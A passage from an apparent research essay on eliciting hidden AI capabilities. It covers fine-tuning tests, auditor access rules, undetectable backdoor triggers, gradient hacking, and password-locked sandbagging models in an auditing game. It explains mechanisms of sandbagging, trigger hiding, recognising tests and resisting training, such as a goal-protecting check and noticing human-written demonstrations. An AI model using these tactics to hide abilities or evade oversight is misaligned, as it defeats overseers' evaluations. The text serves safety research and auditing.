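Fine-tuning is another way to judge how close a model is to some behaviour. If fine-tuning on ten examples is enough for a model to answer questions it had always failed, while a similar model that was never trained on the subject needs thousands, the first model almost certainly had the knowledge already. Without the second model, it would be hard to tell whether ten examples was unusually few.

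Testers also have to be careful about how they measure the amount of fine-tuning. In a 2025 talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper says that even one training step can undo important safeguards if the batch is large enough. One step on 500 examples is in many ways more training than ten steps on eight examples each. A useful report would give the number of examples, the number of steps and the size of each step.

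The choice of fine-tuning examples also matters. Che and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous biology knowledge, added one such model from other researchers, and then tried to restore the knowledge. In some attempts they fine-tuned the models on biology papers, which could have taught the models part of what the test covered. In others they used Wikipedia text with no particular connection to the test, so any recovery was much more likely to come from knowledge the models still had.

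In one set of experiments by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning beat the best of five prompt-based attacks on 64 of 65 models. If that pattern holds for other models, a developer could fine-tune a model on a few examples and treat the result as a probable ceiling on what prompts would achieve. The support for this is empirical. There is no mathematical guarantee that fine-tuning brings out everything a prompt could, because changing the weights is not just a stronger way of changing the prompt.

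Casper would go further and base safety cases for closed models on resistance to this kind of training. But at the time of the talk, even the best defences failed after dozens of examples. A developer who required resistance to a thousand examples would have had to reject almost every model, as would a tester who chose too large a radius. Latent adversarial training, which Casper had worked on for several years, had improved the results but had not solved the problem.

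For a possible schemer, the count is even harder to interpret. A model might start attacking after ten examples because it was already inclined to, or because it readily learns whatever its developer teaches it. A red team can still use the result without deciding between these explanations. Suppose the team has assumed that the real model might succeed three times as often as the adversary. If a few more examples triple the adversary's success rate, that margin was too small. If neither more training nor latent perturbations change the success rate, the team has some reason to think that the adversary is close to the model's full strength.

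### Access without handing over the weights

Most of these tests take little compute. The tampering methods that Che and colleagues used needed less than the leading prompt-search methods. Preparation can be slow, however. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months choosing settings for fine-tuning, so outsiders would save a lot of time by using the developer's own code.

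Developers worry more about security, since anyone who copied the weights could sell them to a competitor or publish them. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that would keep the weights on the developer's servers while giving auditors what they call "de facto white-box" access. Auditors could write their tests using a mock model and then submit the code to run on the real one.

Keeping the model's weights on the server does not protect them if the interface reveals too much. Suppose it returns an activation of 2 and the product of that activation and a weight, which is 6. The auditor can work out that the weight is 3 and could, in principle, reconstruct the rest of the model the same way. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which developers can object to particular requests and someone else settles the dispute. In 2024 they considered it an open research problem to design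 an interface that was flexible and comprehensive but also secure.

The tests in this section should be among the easier to offer, because the auditor mainly needs to see scores. To count training examples, for instance, an auditor could upload 20 of them, have the server train a temporary copy of the model, and get back its accuracy. For a perturbation test, the auditor could specify the score, the layer and the radius, and get back the highest score the server found. An interpretability researcher would usually need to see far more of the activations.

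Auditors who need unrestricted access could work on site in a secure room, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which are standard in financial auditing, would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

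### What the rules say about depth of access

Casper and colleagues report that the publicly known voluntary audits of leading AI systems up to January 2024 had mainly involved black-box access. They add that Google, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code.

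*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors' access to model internals, training processes and company records should increase with the assurance an audit is meant to provide. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and would be the baseline for all frontier developers, and the developers closest to the state of the art should soon reach the second. The top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company itself.

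The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing access into its rules. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a model is exempt if it is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

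The Code is open to interpretation on how much access is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues believe that any of their three access levels can qualify, depending on the risk. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, while a big jump in capability might call for grey-box access. On that reading, a company could follow the Code without letting outsiders compute gradients.

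*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission itself evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when other information is insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Providers that refuse face fines.

More detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that they cover the technical means by which providers must grant access. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that, under the draft, this could include access to model weights, access to the infrastructure hosting the model, and access "to inspect and modify". If "modify" applied to the model itself, experts could perturb and fine-tune it.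 The Commission would have to specify the means and conditions of access in each request under the draft, so an evaluation could also be much shallower.

Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

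The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments, none of which concerns what an auditor may do with a model. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that audits have no completion deadline and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to monitor.

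The government also has a framework for reviewing models before their release, but it has kept it private, a decision that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires, and argues that evaluators need access to sufficient evidence. Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap is real, because a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who only prompts the model.

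## The doubt that weights can settle the matter without being understood

An auditor who can fine-tune a model and perturb its activations still sees only how it behaves after each change. Some researchers doubt that this is enough if the model might be scheming. The model might misbehave only in response to a signal that no tester thinks to try, or training might remove the bad behaviour only on the training examples. The model might also influence its own training. In any of these cases, testers would have to understand what the model is computing before they could trust its behaviour.

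### Triggers that no search will find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently on inputs that meet a secret condition, called the trigger. A schemer that attacks only when it sees a rare signal would act like a model with a backdoor, though nobody would have planted the rule.

A 20-token trigger is not necessarily hard to find, even though there are $10^{100}$ possible strings of that length. Suppose some score inside the model rises a little with each correct token. A tester could try all 100,000 tokens in the first position, keep the best, and move on to the next. That would take at most 2 million runs, and gradients would shorten the search further.

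Now suppose the model checks its input with something like a hash function, so that changing one token changes the result unpredictably. An input with 19 correct tokens then looks no better than one with none. The gradient gives no useful direction, so the tester can only guess, which would take more than $10^{80}$ years at a trillion guesses a second.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such hiding is possible in some settings. They imagine a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer. The company can add a backdoor to any model so that a customer who can only send queries cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. For two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, no efficient algorithm can tell the altered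 model from a clean one, even if the customer has the weights and the training data. The proofs assume, as modern cryptography does, that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

A tester with weight access can do more than send queries, so the result for all models leaves open whether the backdoor would be visible in the weights. The stronger result settles that question, but not for large language models. Draguns and colleagues came closer in 2024. According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), they put a hidden condition directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and claimed that even someone with the weights could not elicit the backdoor behaviour.

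In all these cases, the person hiding something controls more than the training examples. Kaneko asks what an attacker can hide by tampering only with the labels on those examples. If training on the labelled examples produces a model that follows the secret rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that follows it too. The attacker therefore cannot use labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

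Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models applied it to new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies reached 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, and both the backdoored models and the copies stayed at about 50%, no better than chance. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

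This is reassuring about what training produces, but the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which Kaneko acknowledges may be hard to get. A schemer's trigger also might not come from anyone's labels. The model could choose its own, such as seeing the prime factors that no tester could supply in the earlier factoring example. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) uses a similar case, the number RSA-2048, to argue that a sufficiently cautious model will always be better at recognising a test than testers are at disguising one, because factors are easy to check but hard to find.

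A red team can largely avoid this problem because it needs the hidden ability, not the trigger. Cedar, one of the sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' study, had a password made of reserved tokens that never occur in ordinary text. The testers recovered Cedar's full performance on a task by training it on one correct answer, without finding the password. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some of their backdoors survive further training by gradient descent. This is a problem for a developer who wants to clean a model, but a red team can leave the old trigger in place, since it only wants the model to attack without waiting for it.

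This works only if the model could carry out the attack without the trigger. If the trigger also contained something the attack needs, such as instructions from an accomplice, training could not elicit it, and the red team would have to supply it.

In some cases, one can prove that a defence removes a backdoor nobody has found. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands without seeing the germs. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. The $u$ cancels out, but the program has worked on random inputs instead of ones an attacker might have chosen. All three answers are right about 61% of the time,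 so a majority vote over 101 attempts is wrong about 1% of the time.

The method depends on the structure of addition. The paper extends it to other tasks whose correct answers follow, or nearly follow, certain mathematical patterns, such as linear functions and polynomials. Nobody knows of a comparable pattern in software engineering, so a developer cannot yet clean a coding model this way.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

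Fine-tuning produces a different model from the one the developer plans to deploy. If the new model behaves well, that may be only because the training taught it to. Hubinger therefore considers fine-tuning tests useful mainly for measuring capability, not propensity.

Redwood Research describes what might happen when a model hides its strength at chess and a developer fine-tunes it on expert moves. In the best case, training removes the model's tendency to sandbag altogether. But the model might only learn to treat chess questions as a poor opportunity to sandbag, or acquire a reflex to answer them well, and continue to sandbag on everything else. Redwood distinguishes a "global" decision about whether to sandbag at all from a "local" one about a particular type of input. The chess scores would look the same whichever decision had changed.

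In Taylor and colleagues' study, the effect of training on one task carried over to other tasks in one sandbagging model but not in another. Cedar held back on many kinds of task. Training it on one correct answer to a hard science question raised its score by 17 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges and by 41 points at tic-tac-toe. Oak held back only on the hacking challenges. Training it on a general reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score. Training it on one worked hacking example raised its hacking score by 35 points.

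Oak's sandbagging was limited to certain tasks from the start, so there was none for training on the reasoning problem to correct. Cedar's improvement across tasks is consistent with training having removed a general habit of sandbagging, but doesn't prove it, because a smaller, honest model also gained 10 points on reasoning after training on a single coding example.

A real schemer might keep the exception narrow on purpose. Redwood Research imagines a model that checks whether an input resembles the fine-tuning data and sandbags if it doesn't. Training would then teach the model which inputs to treat as exceptions. This strategy would be difficult because the model has no memory of earlier training examples and would have to judge the resemblance while processing a single input.

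In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research points out that a model trained on human-written demonstrations may notice that it didn't write them, because it calculates how likely it was to write each token. It could then imitate experts well when continuing their text and do badly when continuing its own. Developers could make this harder by mixing human-written and model-written passages at irregular intervals, so that the model can't predict whose words come next.

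For a control evaluation, local removal is enough if the training tasks resemble those in the test. Oak's results support the earlier worry about a model that holds back on a single task missing from the training set. If the model knows a kind of attack that the red team hasn't thought of, that attack could stay hidden, and the team's estimate would not cover it.

### Could a model interfere with its own training?

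Fine-tuning might also fail because the model resists it. Hubinger's post *Gradient hacking* introduces that term for a model that deliberately acts so that gradient descent changes it the way it prefers. For example, the model might check whether its goal is still intact and fail badly if it isn't. Gradient descent calculates the effect of changing each weight slightly while keeping the others fixed. Any change to the goal would trigger the check and make performance worse, so training would leave the goal alone and the model would never actually have to fail.

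Hubinger concedes that if the model started failing because of the check, gradient descent would probably remove the check. A commenter on the post objects that the model would indeed start failing. If it fails only once its goal has moved past some threshold, there is no penalty before then for moving the goal closer to the threshold. Training proceeds in steps of a certain size, so one of them will eventually take the goal past it.

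The model could instead do gradually worse as its goal shifts. Let $z$ be the size of the shift and $c$ the strength of the check, and suppose that without the check a larger shift would improve performance. A simple formula for the training loss is

$$L = -z + cz^2.$$

The slope with respect to $z$ is $-1 + 2cz$. If $c$ is 5, the goal stops moving when $z$ reaches 0.1. But the slope with respect to $c$ is $z^2$, or 0.01 at that point, so gradient descent also slowly weakens the check. As $c$ falls, $z$ rises again. If training takes small steps and adjusts $z$ and $c$ at the same rate, $z$ still reaches 1, but takes about 170 times as long as it would without the check.

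A delay that long could outlast a short fine-tuning run. But the formula assumes the model already has a strong check, and nobody has shown how a model could build one. It also assumes that training can weaken the check without damaging anything useful. A model might be able to tie the check to abilities that training needs to preserve, but it would need detailed knowledge of its own weights.

The few attempts to demonstrate gradient hacking have failed. Another commenter on Hubinger's post trained an image classifier to mistake one handwritten digit for another, while keeping the gradients on those digits at zero so that the error would be hard to correct. Ordinary fine-tuning corrected it anyway, though the commenter had not tried very hard to prevent this. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises a long discussion in the online community of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group.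 Participants tried to build an example by hand, but found neither a good one nor a proof that none exists.

Research on protecting models against tampering provides indirect evidence. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* considers a method called TAR, which trains a model's weights to keep its safety properties through later fine-tuning. Developers using TAR control the data and the training algorithm, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning still consistently undo the protection. A model trying to resist fine-tuning on its own has fewer options, so it should find resisting even harder. The post applies this argument only to models of roughly human ability, and notes that better methods of protection may appear.

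Hubinger also expects gradient hacking to be "quite difficult", and would probably trust tests based on supervised fine-tuning until models are well beyond human ability. The exceptions are models that can edit their own weights or store commitments in a database for later. Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable because of exploration hacking, which Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained some models to do.

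Redwood Research worries more about ordinary failures of supervised fine-tuning than about gradient hacking. A future model might, for example, spend a month learning on the job by updating an internal memory. Developers may have no effective way to train that skill directly, so the model could easily hide it. Redwood Research suggests that adding noise to a model or training only parts of it might disrupt gradient hacking if it ever became a concern.

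It is hard to check whether that time has come. To find out whether a model can gradient hack, testers would have to elicit the ability, probably by fine-tuning. A model that had the ability could use it to spoil the fine-tuning, and the testers would see the same failure as with a model that lacked it. Redwood Research calls this a "recursive problem". It already affects practical work. A commenter on *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* reports helping to write a recent safety case that relied on supervised fine-tuning and had no argument for ruling out gradient hacking.

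Testers could partly avoid this circularity by looking for easier skills that gradient hacking would require, such as predicting how training on an example will change the model. If abilities grow gradually, some models should acquire those skills before any model can gradient hack, and fine-tuning would still reveal them. A developer could treat a high score on those skills as a warning that fine-tuning results may soon become unreliable. This plan would fail if ability jumped suddenly from one model to the next.

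### What interpretability would have to deliver

Interpretability would improve on a behavioural test only if testers could use it to learn something reliable about situations they cannot create. One way is to watch the model in use and recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker alters a program so that it gives a different answer on a randomly chosen trigger and on almost no other input. A defender who can read the program sees one input and has to decide whether it is the trigger.

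Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, show how reading the program can help. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the original tree has 1,000 endpoints, and the attacker may change its answer on at most one input in a trillion. If the trigger passes through $a$ questions in the original tree and $b$ in the altered tree, the two trees also disagree on every other input that gives the same answers to those questions. These inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of the total, so $a + b$ must be at least 40, and the trigger must pass through at least 20 questions in one of the trees.

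The original tree rarely goes that deep. A random input has less than about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any particular endpoint 20 or more questions down, and the tree has at most 1,000 such endpoints. A defender who flags every input that takes 20 or more questions will therefore catch the trigger at least 99.9% of the time and raise a false alarm on at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger in advance or run the tree on any other input.

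Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the program computes its answer. They hope a similar defence could recognise the mechanism a deceptive model uses to infer that it is no longer in training. They find defences based on learning less convincing here, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

Their other results show how hard this could be. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against programs in general, because an attacker can scramble the code. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their particular construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obscure in a looser sense. Even simple formulas can hide a trigger well. In one example, an altered formula gives a different output from the original on only one input,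 yet that input doesn't give any part of the formula an unusual combination of values.

A useful tool would also need to produce far fewer false alarms than the deception probes in Taylor and colleagues' study did. If one input in a million is a trigger and the tool wrongly flags 1% of the others, people would have to sort through about 10,000 false alarms for every real trigger.

To rule out scheming before deployment, a developer would need an alarm and enough understanding of the model's computation to exclude any other mechanism that could lead to an attack. *Gradient hacking* adds that checking only the finished model might be too late, because a deceptive model could have steered training towards a version that behaves just as badly without any recognisable deceptive reasoning. Hubinger therefore wants checks throughout training, which would have to be efficient enough to repeat many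 times. In 2023 Hubinger saw no reliable way to measure how well researchers understand a model, so a developer could not have known when the checks were good enough.

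## Whether fine-tuning on demonstrations recovers hidden abilities

Researchers can check whether fine-tuning works more easily than they can check whether they understand a model. They can fine-tune a password-locked model on examples of good work, without using the password, and measure how much of the hidden ability returns. In most published experiments nearly all of it does, sometimes after a single example. The failures also matter, because a red team could face the same conditions without a password it could use to measure what it had missed.

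### Why imitation should work

Suppose a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 5% when it holds back and 80% when it tries. Supervised fine-tuning penalises the model by the negative logarithm of that probability, about 3.0 when it holds back and 0.2 when it tries, so each training step moves the weights towards trying. If the model already has the ability, training only has to change whether the model uses it, which should take far fewer examples than teaching the ability from scratch.

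More generally, let $q$ be the distribution of the demonstrator's answers and $p_\theta$ the distribution of the model's. Averaged over many demonstrations, the training loss is

$$H(q) + D(q \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

$H(q)$ depends only on how varied the demonstrator's answers are, so training cannot reduce it. $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's answers differ from the demonstrator's, and is zero only if the two distributions match. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a statement about accuracy:

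$$|A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{demonstrator}}| \le \sqrt{D/2}.$$

If training brings $D$ down to 0.02, the model's accuracy can differ from the demonstrator's by at most 10 percentage points. This holds even if the model is scheming, so a model that imitates a good demonstrator this closely must also do well on the same kind of question.

In practice the guarantee is hard to use. $D$ covers the whole answer, so for a 500-token answer the divergence would have to average 0.00004 per token. Testers also see only the total loss and usually don't know how much of it is $H(q)$. They have to run the fine-tuned model on new questions and count the correct answers.

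The inequality also implies that imitating a weaker demonstrator can keep a model's ability hidden. Suppose the demonstrator is right 60% of the time and the model is capable of 95%. With $D$ at 0.02, the fine-tuned model cannot exceed 70%, and closer imitation would hide more of its ability. This is why Redwood Research expects fine-tuning to bring out ability only up to the level of the demonstrations or the model's capacity to imitate them, whichever is lower.

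Fine-tuning also rewards copying the demonstrator's method, which is a disadvantage if the model has a better one. Balesni and colleagues gave the hypothetical example of a model that solves physics problems best by simulation. The study that introduced password-locked models appears to have found a real case.

### The password-locking study

In *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) wanted to know when fine-tuning is enough to reveal an ability that prompting misses. For each problem $x$, they collected a weak answer from a less capable model and a strong answer from a better source. They then trained a model on both kinds of pair:

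$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\ y_{\text{weak}})\} \cup \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\ y_{\text{strong}})\}.$$

Training used the standard supervised fine-tuning loss, so the model learned two ways of answering and used the password to choose between them. In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, which taught the model to respond to one particular phrase rather than to any odd text.

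The researchers locked models with about 7 billion parameters on 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code to critique, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They then tried to unlock the models by fine-tuning them many times over on the same few good answers to prompts without the password.

On the tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest that a long answer gives the model more to learn from and is harder to memorise. An MMLU answer is one letter out of four, which carries at most two bits of information. This is encouraging for control evaluations, since an attack would usually be a long piece of code or a long series of actions.

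The critiques were the exception. The reference critiques were correct by definition but written in a style unfamiliar to the model, and training on them left it well short of what it could do with the password. The researchers think the model could not imitate the references well. It had learned its best critiques from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on samples of those critiques restored nearly full performance. A red team without the password might have mistaken the lower score from the reference critiques for the model's limit.

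Poor demonstrations also limited recovery. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama 7B itself, probably because they could not learn all of its errors. But their scores often stayed far below the password score, however many examples they were trained on. The researchers note that this weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw from its 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

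Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked others. A model fine-tuned on 512 examples from a single branch of mathematics recovered fully on the other branches, and recovery also carried over between mathematics and programming. On MMLU, the amount of carry-over varied with the subject. Models with a separate password for each subject behaved in broadly the same way, although their locks were less reliable to begin with.

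If testers can't get good demonstrations but can tell good answers from bad ones, they can use reinforcement learning. In the version the study calls expert iteration, the locked model made 640 attempts, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the programming and critique performance but worked badly for mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model with only 1 billion parameters and produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

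These locked models may be easier to unlock than a schemer would be. Fine-tuning them on the weak model's answers, which were no better than their own, slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks. Almost any training apparently unlocked them a little, though much less than good demonstrations did. The researchers also trained very small models on a toy problem, locking some from the start and others only after they had learned the task. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, and they may be the better comparison for a schemer that learned to hold back during its main training.

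Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* says that the password-locked models probably didn't understand that they were sandbagging, but may still be an adequate analogy for models that do. Greenblatt and colleagues raise a related worry that a real model's reasons for hiding an ability could depend on context in much more complicated ways than whether a password is present.

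### Tougher locks and fewer examples

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) tested both ordinary password-locked models and circuit-broken ones, which are harder to unlock. To make a circuit-broken model, the researchers password-locked a model and then trained its internal activations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password was missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions but steering the model's activations could not, and that only fine-tuning worked for code.

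Le and colleagues dispute the steering result, at least for multiple-choice questions, because a different way of editing activations succeeded in their experiments. They confirm that fine-tuning works on ordinary locks. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 90% to 103% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores.

However, fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap on a circuit-broken model that the researchers built themselves, even though the model scored within 4 percentage points of the original's best when it had the password. More or better examples might have helped, but a safety case that relied on this standard round of fine-tuning would have badly underestimated a model that still had nearly all of its ability.

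Results on the original models from *The Elicitation Game* are also mixed. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four of these models on a small number of correct answers. They compared this with two kinds of prompting and with their own method, which trains only selected attention heads, the components a model uses to draw on earlier parts of the text. The table gives the percentage of questions each model then answered correctly.

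| Method | Locked, base model | Locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

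On the ordinary locks, a line or two of prompting did much better than conventional fine-tuning. The models clearly still had the ability, but fine-tuning failed to recover most of it. This fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice questions require hundreds of examples. A red team therefore can't assume that fine-tuning will reveal everything a prompt would, even though it did in nearly all of Che and colleagues' comparisons.

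The outcome also depended heavily on chance. Results from five runs of full fine-tuning on the locked base model had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed ordinary models to underperform and then trained them on four correct answers. One model, Qwen3-32B, averaged 64% on MMLU after full fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Using eight or sixteen examples reduced the variation. A red team could also train several copies and keep the strongest, since it needs only one strong adversary.

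### The auditing game

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. A December 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether a team could detect sandbagging without that knowledge. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every honest model, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

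Both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that had learned to imitate an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Oak's "password" was a two-space indent in the description of its tools. With the usual four spaces, it underperformed on hacking challenges.

The red team also gave some of the models odd traits to mislead the blue team. Baobab, an honest model, and Oak both overused double negatives. Maple, also honest, sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. Yew was the 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look like a larger model performing badly.

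In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes on the models' activations, but could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to sixteen demonstrations from a stronger model.

| Model | What it really was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
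|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The scoring rules rewarded extreme probabilities, so the team was probably less sure than the probabilities it gave. Still, it reported after the first phase that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

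Reading transcripts didn't help against Cedar because the red team had trained it to match the weaker model's full distribution over possible next words, so its mistakes were ones a weaker model really makes. In an easier practice game, one sandbagger had learned from examples of deliberate failure, and errors such as multiplying a number by 10 for no reason revealed that it was sandbagging. The honest models in that game showed no strange behavior, and the blue team didn't accuse any of them.

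Prompting was no better. The blue team ran the models with sixteen system prompts and with solved examples, expecting sandbaggers to improve more than honest models, but Cedar improved less than Yew. Some prompts that should have been useless, including Bible verses, raised honest models' scores. An 8-point gain on the hacking challenges did make the blue team suspect Oak, but the team was even more confident, wrongly, that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems.

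### Probes, noise and refusals

The deception probes had been the best evidence available in the first phase. The blue team trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it was told to play an honest character from those when it was told to play a dishonest one. Cedar's scores were clearly elevated on many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and Maple looked deceptive until a later analysis used a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations as the baseline.

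The blue team checked the probes by asking each model to sandbag and seeing whether its deception score went up. Oak's score did not, so the team rightly ignored that probe, which left it with no useful signal for Oak. The team also didn't trust the Cedar result enough to act on it. This is a practical drawback of methods that depend on interpreting activations, because the team had the right answer but could not confirm it.

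After the game, Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the models' weights to see whether it would disrupt sandbagging. They measured the improvement ratio

$$\xi = \frac{\text{highest accuracy at any noise level}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}.$$

The ratio of accuracy with noise to accuracy without it averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well. A model that starts at 40% accuracy would rise to 43.8% in the first case and 41.5% in the second. Chance would not easily explain the difference between the averages, but individual results varied too much for an auditor to rely on them. Noise had worked much better on models that were only following a prompt to sandbag, where the ratio was typically about 2.

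The blue team also tried anti-refusal training, in which a model learns to comply with harmful requests. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered hidden abilities this way. In the auditing game, refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagger improved and most scores got worse. Other training settings tried after the game did not change this.

Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used training requests much closer to the evaluation tasks. Those studies were designed to remove sandbagging and did not also need to avoid improving honest models. The difference may therefore come from the training examples rather than from anything special about refusals. When Cedar and Oak held back on a task, they attempted it and did badly rather than refusing.

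This matters for red teams that use a helpful-only model as their adversary, because a model that has stopped refusing to attack may still attack badly on purpose. Redwood Research expected such training to remove habits that appear across many tasks, and Cedar's sandbagging was that broad.

### Removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

Training on a demonstration of the task itself recovered hidden abilities in both sandbaggers. For each task, the blue team trained the model repeatedly on a stronger model's solution to one problem it had struggled with. Cedar's gains matched how much it had been holding back on each task, and its scores rose above its scores with the password. Maple showed no suspicious improvement, so the blue team largely cleared it.

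Training Oak on other tasks didn't change its hacking score, which misled the team into lowering its suspicion of Oak from 93% to 49%. The team had no time to try the single hacking demonstration that later raised Oak's score by 35 points, or to train Yew at all. The final score of two out of five therefore understates what fine-tuning could have done with more time.

More time wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because honest models improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, as much as the small honest Llama gained on reasoning problems. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, but only because the computer opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning game they had seen.

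Even when a model really is sandbagging, its gain from fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much ability was hidden. Oak improved by 35 points after training but by only 13 when given its password. The remaining 22 points must have come from something other than removing the password lock, such as learning how to approach the challenges.

The blue team also inflated the gains by testing the model at several points during training and keeping the best result. If each score had an independent random error of about 5 points, the best of ten scores would be nearly 8 points too high on average. Overestimating is fairly harmless for a red team that wants an upper limit on ability, but it makes honest models look as if they had been hiding abilities.

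Suppose that 5 of 100 models sandbag, and that fine-tuning raises the scores of all 5 sandbaggers and a fifth of the 95 honest models by at least 10 points. An auditor who flagged every gain of that size would catch all 5 sandbaggers but wrongly accuse 19 honest models. A red team that only wanted full performance could use all 24 improved models without knowing which had sandbagged.

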